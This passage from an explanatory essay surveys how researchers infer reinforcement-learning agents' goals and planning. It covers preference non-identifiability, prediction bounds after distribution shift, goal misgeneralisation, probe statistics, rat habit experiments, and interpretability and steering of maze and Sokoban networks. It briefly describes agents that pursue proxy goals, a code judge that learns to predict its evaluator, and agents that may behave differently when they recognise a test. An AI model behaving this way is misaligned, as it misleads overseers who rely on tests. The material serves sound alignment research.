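These results assume that the agent acts optimally. Without that assumption, its behaviour has two unknown causes, its goal and how well it pursues that goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the second cause a *planner*, meaning any rule *p* that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its proof applies to any policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

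Take a mouse at a fork, with cheese down one branch and nothing down the other. It always goes to the cheese. At least three descriptions fit:

| Value of cheese | Value of the empty branch | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | Takes the branch with the higher value |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the branch with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Goes to the cheese whatever the values |

A mouse that likes cheese and is good at getting it will make the same choice at every fork as a mouse that dislikes cheese and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. Further probes therefore can't tell the two mice apart, though they can show whether an agent's goal is green tiles or starred ones.

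Choosing the simplest description doesn't identify the goal when several descriptions are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner together. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the mouse that hates cheese is about as simple as the mouse that likes it. The third description is hardly more complex than the policy itself, which every description has to reproduce, so no description can be much simpler. They also argue that a sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than these odd ones, because it must specify many particular biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or wine. That argument is weaker for an agent in a gridworld, which doesn't have all those biases to specify.

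The choice of goal makes no difference when predicting what a frozen policy will do, because all three mice behave identically. It would matter to someone improving the mouse's skills, because a more competent cheese-hating mouse would run away from cheese. It also matters when a machine infers what a person wants in order to serve them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the machine infers the wrong goal, the loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

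Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, provided that the variables in the code represent what their names suggest. We could also show her Bob's cards and see what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work for a human Alice, but point out that we already assume a lot when we interpret another person's actions.

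### How much does an assumption of competence settle?

An obvious reply is that nobody believes in the cheese-hating mouse, because we ordinarily assume that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want. Suppose any mouse takes the better branch for its goal at least 90% of the time. A cheese-liking mouse then goes to the cheese at ten forks in a row with probability at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a cheese-hating mouse the probability is at most 0.1¹⁰, so ten such choices favour the liking over the hating by at least about 3.5 billion to 1. A mouse that chose at random would do the same with probability 1/1024, so they also favour the liking over random choice by more than 350 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object to this reply. They call such premises *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them, but also that humans must share some of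 them, and they hope that a few will be enough.

The assumption does worse when an agent's mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a mouse seeks cheese but, because of a quirk in its training, can't recognise it in the bottom row. When it sees no cheese, it goes to the corner where the cheese usually was. In ten tests with the cheese in the bottom row, it goes to the corner every time. If the cheese and the corner are the only candidate goals, the same calculation wrongly favours the corner by 3.5 billion to 1, because it counts the ten misses as independent when a single defect caused them all. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem with methods that assume humans err at random, because repeated systematic errors distort the inference. The remedy is to test competence separately. If the mouse finds the cheese everywhere except in the bottom row, "it seeks cheese but has a blind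 spot" explains its behaviour much better than "it seeks the corner".

Assuming that the agent is competent does not show whether its goal is the green tile or the starred tile, since a perfectly competent agent with either goal would pass every probe so far. The assumption rules out bizarre candidate goals but leaves the ordinary ones.

### What a competent agent might do after a change

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) let the observer make strong assumptions about the agent's competence and calculate what remains uncertain. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model needn't exist as a separate part of the network. They also assume *grounding*, meaning that the model correctly predicts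 the effects of every decision in the training environment, though it may be wrong about any other environment. In the basic version, the observer even knows the agent's utility.

Now something changes, and a variable that used to vary takes a fixed value *z*. Let the utility *Y* be either 0 or 1, and compare two decisions, *d* and *d*\*. In cases where the variable would have had the value *z* anyway, the agent's model must agree with what the observer saw in training. In the other cases it could predict anything, and the worst possibility for *d* is that *d* always yields 0 and *d*\* always yields 1. So the agent's *preference gap*, the expected utility of *d* minus that of *d*\*, could be as low as

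$$\min\Delta_{d>d^*}=P_d(z,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,Y=0)-1$$

where $P_d(z,Y=1)$ is the probability in training of finding both *z* and *Y* = 1 after decision *d*. If the result is above zero, the agent will not choose *d*\*, whatever its model predicts about the unseen cases. If it isn't, the observer can't use *d* to rule out *d*\*. Bellot and colleagues prove a more general formula for agents that receive some information before they decide.

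Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Of every 100 patients in training, 40 had a certain level of blood pressure. At that level, A worked for all 40, while B would have worked for 20. The new patients also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. An observer can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice for these patients, because its preference gap could be as low as 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 in favour of A and 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in favour of B. One model that fits the training data perfectly predicts that A will work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. Another fits equally well and predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. With the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out B only if more than two thirds of the training patients had had that level of blood pressure.

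Observing the agent in several environments narrows these ranges. At the other extreme, an agent that knows something has changed, but not how, could prefer either decision by any amount, and no data from training would narrow that range.

The calculation so far assumes the utility is known, but a probe is meant to discover it. Bellot and colleagues therefore also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the patient's health. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to health, we can't conclude anything about the AI's choices after the change. If the proxy counts at least 90% of truly healthy patients as healthy, the gaps could be as low as −0.64 and −0.82. Even at 100%, the lower bound on the first gap is −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the assumption doesn't cover how the proxy rates ill patients.

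The bounds also require data on the consequences of every decision. A trained mouse that always takes the same route doesn't provide such data, but records from early in training, when it was still trying other moves, might.

### Goals that agree throughout training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the tie between two goals a formal definition. Let *U* be the training objective, $\tilde U$ another utility function, and $\mathcal S$ the set of distributions used in training. The environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two if

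$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E^\pi_\sigma[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal S$$

This condition requires the same policies to be optimal for both objectives in every training distribution. It is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' condition for a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that every policy optimal for one of the objectives also be optimal for the other.

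Two goals can be ambiguous without the difference mattering. Friedl and colleagues call $\tilde U$ *substantially divergent* if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly at *U*. A proxy that rewards only the first visit to a corner might not be substantially divergent, since one policy that is optimal for it visits the corner and then fetches the cheese.

Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally throughout $\mathcal S$. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, this method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. An agent that always pursues $\tilde U$ is also optimal for *U* in training, so the method may produce it. Somewhere outside training, that agent will competently pursue $\tilde U$ and do very badly at *U*.

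If a developer discards every agent that fails a probe, the probes become part of the selection, and the lemma still applies to any two goals that agree in both training and probes. If the tile is green and starred in all of them, the method may still produce an agent that seeks green. The lemma shows only that this is possible. How often training produces the wrong goal is an empirical question, because real training is more likely to produce some goals than others that earn the same reward, as the agents that preferred yellow gems showed.

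Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that answer questions. For instance, a model trained to judge whether code is correct might instead learn to predict what its human evaluator would say. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the two goals earn the same reward. They lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the evaluator to notice.

They also say that the earlier bounds, by Bellot and colleagues, consider only proxies that remain correlated with the true utility when the environment changes. But Bellot and colleagues write that they don't need to know how the proxy and the true utility are related outside training. In the medical example, their assumption does concern the training data, and the ranges are wide because nothing more is known about the relationship.

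### What do 300 passes show?

Suppose a researcher draws 300 levels at random, independently of each other, and the agent passes them all. If it failed in a fraction *p* of such levels, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% that is 0.049. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce the record less than 5% of the time, and the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The exact limit is

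$$1-0.05^{1/300}=0.99\%$$

If an agent passes all *n* probes, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes without a failure. The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. The probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the researcher had reason to believe before testing.

The limit applies only to the distribution the levels came from. If the level generator paints every goal tile green, 300 passes are no evidence about blue tiles. The problem is easier to overlook when the generator produces a few distinguishing levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 is a distinguishing level, and the agent fails all of those and no others. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 random probes. Its failure rate is below 1%, as the researcher concluded, but if half of the levels in later use are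 distinguishing levels, the agent will fail half the time.

If no kind of level is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. In the example *k* is 500, so an upper limit of 1% in the test becomes 500% in use, which excludes no failure rate. The calculation also does not hold if the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

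The limit also does not apply to other agents from the same training procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one exception among 512 agents. If that is the true rate, a researcher who trained 300 agents would have a 56% chance of seeing no exceptions.

### Random probes or a search for failures?

Sometimes sampling is unnecessary. On the open 7 × 7 grid, a researcher can run a deterministic agent in all 49 × 48 = 2,352 combinations of start and goal. Adding walls makes sampling necessary, because each of the other 47 squares may or may not be a wall. That gives about 141 trillion layouts for each start and goal, many of them without a path to the goal.

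A random sample can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the agent fails in one level in 10,000, and only when the goal lies at the end of a long dead end, which is true of 1% of levels. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 random probes is 3%. If all 300 probes come from that 1% of levels, where the agent fails one time in 100, the chance is 95%. A researcher who instead suspected long corridors and tested only levels with them might find no failures.

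An adversarial search can find failures without the tester first guessing which shortcut the agent learned. It edits levels and keeps the variants where the agent does worse, as ACCEL does in training, but with the policy frozen. The search should look for high regret rather than low reward, or it will drift towards unsolvable mazes. It will work well if levels where the agent nearly fails are only a few edits away from levels where it does fail, and poorly if each failure is surrounded by levels that the agent handles easily.

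A random sample and an adversarial search also support different conclusions. One failure in a solvable level refutes the claim that the agent always reaches the goal, however the researcher found that level, but it doesn't show how common failures are. For the targeted probes above, researchers can still calculate the overall failure rate, because a rate of 1% within 1% of the levels is 0.01% overall. But when a search reaches a level through a long series of edits, nobody knows how likely that level was to begin with. A search that finds no failure doesn't provide a confidence level either, since the search may have been weak. It makes sense to use random probes to estimate how often the agent fails and a search to find out how it fails.

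A probe that the agent passes may also eliminate rival goals, so looking for failures is not the best way to identify the goal. Amin and Singh tested a method that chooses probes for this purpose. On a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In each round, the method compared ten random mazes and picked the one that would exclude the largest share of the remaining reward functions if the agent gave the least informative response possible.

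When mazes were chosen selectively, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The selective method needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. The best single maze left an error above 5. With random choice, the error seemed to stop falling, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. However, the simulated agents acted optimally, and their rewards depended only on position.

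## Does an agent that passes plan ahead, or only react?

The planner on the 7 × 7 grid is so named because it found its way around a wall. The three probes don't show that it worked out a route before moving, because a policy that had stored the right move for every square in those levels would also have passed. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats when they tried to distinguish an animal that considers where an action leads from one that repeats whatever was rewarded before.

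### Habits that look like plans

The classic test is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson used with rats in 1981. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and the other lever for pellets of a second flavour. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. The rat then gets both levers back, but neither delivers food any more. A rat that presses to get a particular pellet should now avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour, while a rat that presses only because pressing was rewarded in the past should use both levers as before.

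The experimenter withholds the food for the same reason that a probe allows no further training. If the lever still delivered spoiled pellets, the rat could learn during the test to stop pressing it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate far fewer pellets after the illness, but while the levers gave no food, they pressed as much as rats that had never been ill. Once the levers delivered pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the healthy ones. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, by contrast, rats that had just eaten their fill of one food pressed less for it within the first five minutes, before either lever had delivered anything.

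Rats can press levers as a goal-directed action or out of habit, and long practice can turn the goal-directed action into a habit. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* calls an action goal-directed if the animal performs it with the goal in memory, and otherwise calls it a habit. That definition is stricter than the one used here, because it depends on what happens inside the animal and ours concerns only behaviour.

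An experimenter can't run this test on a trained mouse agent in a maze. The agent's weights no longer change and it never observes reward, so the only way to teach it that cheese has gone bad is to train it again.

The *two-step task* tests for planning over a long series of quick choices. On each trial, the subject chooses action A or action B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the destinations are swapped. The subject then makes a second choice, which is rewarded with a probability that drifts over time. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and gets a reward. A subject that only repeats rewarded actions will be more likely to choose A on the next trial, while one that plans will be more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*.

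Akam and colleagues simulated several agents on a simpler version of the task, with no second choice. The two actions' destinations swap on 20% of trials. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. One agent, called "reward-as-cue", has no model of where the actions lead. It uses the state it reached on the last trial, and whether it got a reward there, as a signal, and has learned which action to take after each of the four possible signals. The table shows which action each agent favours on the trial after it chose A.

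| Result of choosing A | Repeats rewarded actions | Plans | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A | A | A |
| Reward in *b* | A | B | B |
| No reward in *a* | B | B | B |
| No reward in *b* | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, so the usual analysis, which looks at how one trial affects the next, would count a four-line habit as planning. The result of a single trial indicates the better state 80% of the time. Leaving aside the trials just after the better and worse states swap, an agent with this habit therefore chooses correctly on 80% of trials, reaches the better state on 68% and gets a reward on about 61%. In the simulations, an agent that repeats rewarded actions got a reward on 59.4% of trials and a planning agent on 64.9%. An animal with enough practice would therefore have a reason to acquire the habit.

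Looking further back than the last trial distinguishes this agent from a planning agent, because earlier trials affect only the planning agent's choices. But a second habit-like agent also passes that check. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and takes the action it has fixed for that state. Its rewards did not differ significantly from the planning agent's. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a full model of each agent to the data and comparing the fits, but this method works only if the researcher has thought of the alternative agent.

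The simplified task could also mislead in another way. Even the agent that only repeats rewarded actions showed the planner's pattern. When it strongly preferred one action, that action was usually correct, and a correct choice leads more often to a reward in the usual state or to no reward in the unusual one. These outcomes therefore tended to come before a repeated choice without causing it. The pattern disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether each choice had been correct.

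A later paper, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, changes the task rather than the analysis. Occasionally, the usual destinations of the two actions swap permanently. After a swap, a reward in *a* no longer means that A is the better action. A fixed rule from signals to actions therefore stops working, but a subject that tracks where the actions lead can adjust. The swap breaks a shortcut in the same way as moving the cheese does.

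### How large a table of moves would the grid need?

The reward-as-cue agent needs a table with only four entries. On the open 7 × 7 grid, a table with one entry for every pair of agent and goal positions would have 49 × 48 = 2,352 entries, each storing one of four moves, and would take less than 600 bytes. An agent using this table would reach every goal from every start by a shortest path. It would pass all the probes that move only the goal or the start, without planning beyond its next step.

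Walls make the table far larger. Each pair of positions allows 2<sup>47</sup> wall layouts, so a complete table would need

$$49\times 48\times 2^{47}\approx 3.3\times 10^{17}$$

entries. Even if only one layout in a million had a path to the goal, about 330 billion entries would remain. An agent that trained for 200 million steps could have visited fewer than one in a thousand of those.

Suppose the agent relies on a table that covers only some of the layouts a level generator can produce, and it fails on the rest. If the agent passes 300 random probes, the table remains plausible only if it covers about 99% of those layouts, and the same limit applies to any other cause of failure. This argument depends on the walls because they make the number of layouts too large for a small table to cover. On the open grid, or with a generator that could produce only a few thousand mazes, 300 passes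 would leave a small table entirely plausible.

Ruling out a table doesn't prove that the agent searches, because a short rule can solve many mazes. In a maze without loops, for example, an agent could block every dead end that contains neither itself nor the goal, and repeat this until only the route to the goal remains open. This rule never compares two routes or predicts the result of a move. A maze with a loop would reveal the rule's limits, because a short route and a long one could both remain open and the rule has no way to choose between them. Another rule might also make that choice, perhaps by spreading a signal out from the goal one square at a time and moving to whichever neighbour the signal reaches first, but many people would call that a search. The more varied the probes are, the closer a rule that passes them all must be to planning, but behaviour alone doesn't show when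 the rule counts as planning.

### What competence implies about the inside

Behaviour can still establish something about what an agent has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an approximately correct model of its environment. By a *world model* they mean an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability *p* that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

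The theorem concerns agents that receive an instruction. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the sequence is its depth. The agent needn't be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed rules. The agent must see the whole state, have at least two actions, and act deterministically. Then the policy alone determines a model whose errors satisfy

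$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}\;p(1-p)}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it chooses. For example, a mouse on an icy floor might slip on 25% of its moves. A researcher tells it either to slip at most *k* times in its next 100 moves or to slip more than *k* times, and to show by its first action which it will attempt. A competent mouse will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 24 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 25 or more. The researcher can estimate the slip rate from the value of *k* at which the mouse switches. With a failure rate δ of 0.1, the bound allows an error of up to 0.20 in the slip rate for goals of depth 11, and 0.065 for depth 101.

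Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the result shows a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, the table with 2,352 entries contains a map of the open grid, because its entries for neighbouring squares record which move leads from each square to the next, but an agent that looks up one entry at a time never uses the table as a map.

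The theorem also gives little information about a mouse that fetches cheese. Reaching the cheese, wherever it lies, is a goal of depth 1, and with *n* = 1 the bound divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action, its policy carries no information about the environment's probabilities. Neither result settles the case of a single distant goal, which falls between them. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers environments that the agent sees only in part.

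The procedure also can't be used on its own to learn an agent's goal, because it takes the goal as an input from the instruction. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal but requires knowledge of how the environment works. A researcher who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs about its surroundings therefore can't simply run one method after the other.

### A maze network that tracks the cheese

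The other approach is to examine the network's internals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this for one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was at a random position within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current image alone.

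Mini and colleagues placed the cheese outside the training region and kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it either continued towards the corner or went to neither. It therefore found cheese in new places much more often than a pure corner-seeker would, but much less often than its maze-solving skill would allow.

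Three distances helped predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Predictions based on all three were correct for 82.4% of runs, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased.

Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. If the agent planned by comparing routes, only the number of steps should matter, because a mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers describe the effect as cheese-seeking triggered by visual closeness, which sounds more like a reaction than a plan. An earlier account of the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes a maze in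 which the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and then went to the corner.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first seems. The two distances from the fork are strongly correlated (0.89), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. The estimated effect was zero in three networks, close to zero in three others and slightly reversed in one. Each analysis could have missed a small effect, because it used only about 550 mazes and a method that sets weak effects to zero. A planner that misjudged the length of its routes might also favour cheese that looks close.

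Halfway through the network, 128 *channels* each hold a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels in which the high values moved with it. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. If the channels only pass on the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and when it is somewhere else, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved.

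The results roughly fit. In 200 mazes, copied values changed the agent's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place. They also changed it 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry something else. A second comparison, over all the open squares of 30 mazes, showed a weaker effect. The action probabilities changed by 1.26% on average when the values were copied without regard to the cheese's position, and by 0.88% when the positions matched. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. But averaging over every square makes such effects look small, because on most squares the cheese's position hardly affects the next move.

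Next, the researchers removed the cheese and set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of the channels, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number's position. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per move, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten moves less than 3% of the time, so the steering is far from precise. It worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit. The network evidently has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

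These experiments show that the agent's moves depend on an internal record of where the cheese is. They don't show how the network turns that record into a move. It could search for a route, or it could have a learned tendency to move toward the cheese.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a better place to look for planning because the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The agent has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but unlike the maze network, it has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

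The researchers trained activation decoders to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other decoders predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. The board doesn't directly show either answer, because both depend on the agent's later moves. Each decoder's input was only the 32 activations in one layer for that square. It still did far better than a decoder given the board itself, which suggests that the agent had already done much of the computation needed to choose its future moves.

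Together, the decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the decoded plan started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it more time but no new information, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later moves. Agents of this type also solve more levels when given such a delay, whereas an agent that only looked up its moves in a table would gain nothing from waiting.

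The decoders show that the plans are present in the activations, but only an intervention can show that the agent follows them. An intervention compares the agent's action probabilities for an observation *x* with and without an edit to the activations *h*:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad\pi(a\mid x,\ do(h=h'))$$

If the second differs from the first in the way that the supposed meaning of *h* predicts, the network uses what the decoder found. This is the same *do* operation as in the T-maze, applied to the network instead of the agent's location.

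The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They edited the activations to mark the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to mark the first square of the long route with the direction to take. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. The table gives the success rates.

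| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly well in some cases, though results varied widely between random directions. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. For the box, the comparison is most convincing at the third layer and least convincing at the first.

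In the researchers' examples, marking only the first square of the long route changed the agent's decoded plan to follow that route to the end. A policy that only reacted to the marked square could have taken one odd step and then returned to its usual path. The edit seems to have affected a process that completes partial plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of that process in a network of the same design. They found that the plan can be read without a decoder. In certain channels, which they call *path channels*, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. They counted 59 path channels among the 96 channels in the network's three layers. When they stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell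 by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because the share still fell by 41.3% when they did this to only 37 path channels, picked at random.

The network starts its plan by raising the values on a few squares beside the boxes and the targets. Connections between neighbouring squares then extend each piece of route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The routes tend to run straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other until only the slightly stronger one is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

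This account leads to predictions that decoding alone would not have suggested. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards. On a 40 × 40 board, a route must stay active over many more squares, so the researchers multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4. The agent then solved a level of that size. They analysed one network in detail and found the same main parts in four others they had trained separately.

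They also tested how reliably an edit could make the agent choose a different next move, using 10,000 steps of play:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold only the next move | 98.9–99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Directions from a decoder for boxes | 82.5% |
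| Directions from a decoder for the agent | 20.7% |

The highest figures are the least informative about planning, since a purely reactive agent must also represent its next move somewhere. The figures for the agent's own path are low partly because those channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% shows a weakness of decoders. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the decoders also gave weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. That helps prediction, but it makes an edit along the same direction less effective, because part of the edit changes channels that don't control the move.

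The agent chooses routes differently from a textbook planner, which would calculate the total penalty for each route and pick the smallest. Each step in Sokoban loses the agent 0.1 points, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of route length in the path channels. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner and so gets a head start. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They regard the agent as a mesa-optimiser, but whether it is one depends partly on whether choosing routes this way counts as ranking options by an objective.

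Not every capable agent can be expected to form plans of this kind. In Sokoban, failing to look ahead has severe consequences, and a network that repeats its layers on a grid is well suited to extending routes square by square. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports evidence of planning in a network without such repetition and in a version of Pac-Man, but leaves open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

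At least one preliminary result is negative. It comes from a 5-million-parameter agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Decoders that read the agent's activations predicted which item it would gather or make next, but decoders given only the agent's observation did about as well. The activations therefore gave no sign of a goal beyond what the situation already suggested. Editing the activations along the decoders' directions didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

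Changing the agent's weights worked better. Copies of the agent received further training on a single new task, such as killing cows or making torches. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the most altered weights into the original agent made it perform the new task about as well as the copy. But each task needed its own set of weights, and the experiments found no part of the network that could be redirected to any goal, as the maze network could be directed to a chosen square. This looks more like a collection of reflexes, each tied to one goal, than long-range reasoning with a replaceable target. The agent might still reason in a form that simple decoders can't read, and the transplanted weights came from additional training, so they are weaker evidence of what the original agent was doing.

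### What an edit leaves open about the goal

The Sokoban edits made the agent take a longer route to the same destination, and it still solved the level. This is good evidence that the agent was following a plan, but it doesn't show what the plan's goal was. If every target were a certain colour, an agent whose goal is to put boxes on targets would form the same plans as one whose goal is to put boxes on squares of that colour, and both would respond to the edits in the same way.

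Edits that do seem to change the goal can be interpreted in more than one way. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference throughout the run, the mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese. The edit probably hid the cheese from the mouse, because in many mazes the edited mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese to see. The same difference worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding it instead of subtracting it had no effect, as one would expect if the mouse could already see the cheese. If the edit had instead removed the mouse's desire for cheese, it would have been the nearest thing to outcome devaluation in a frozen network. After devaluation, a rat that no longer wants a pellet still recognises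 it, and an experimenter can check this by offering the pellet and watching the rat leave it.

Researchers often conclude that a network has a model of the world because editing part of the network changes its behaviour as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this reasoning may be circular, because expecting a sensible response to such an edit already assumes that the agent has a causal model. The objection is weaker when the edit could easily have failed. The mouse might have ignored the number written into its channel, as it did in some parts of the maze, and the Sokoban agent might have kept to the short route.

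An edit can also put a network into a state that would never arise in normal play. In the maze study, the copied values are less prone to this problem than the handwritten ones because the network produced them itself, though in a different maze.

Even a flawless edit can't show which feature of the cheese attracts the mouse. Writing a position into the channel shows that the mouse goes to the position the channel marks, but not whether the channel responds to cheese or to anything small and yellow, because the cheese was the only such object in all of these mazes. To find out, a researcher would need to put another yellow object in the maze and record both the channel and the mouse. If the channel marks the new object and the mouse goes there, the mouse was probably seeking something yellow. If the channel doesn't respond and the mouse still goes there, the object attracts the mouse through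 something other than the 11 channels.

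## How far do results from toy environments carry?

Adding another yellow object to the cheese mazes would take one new image and a few hundred test runs. Experiments outside small worlds rarely take so little work. In a gridworld, an algorithm can also compute the best move from every square, so a researcher can mark each of an agent's moves as right or wrong and check that a probe is solvable. The researcher also has a nearly complete list of the features an agent could be pursuing, because the environment's designers had to draw them.

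Each stage of training took only 3 million steps, which let Brown and Young train 298 agents. Testing them all on every pair of objects took about 8.2 million episodes. Because Brown and Young knew every colour and shape, they could also see that training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another feature that the goal did not have. Nobody could repeat this with a large language model, which costs too much to train hundreds of times and learns from more text than anyone could read.

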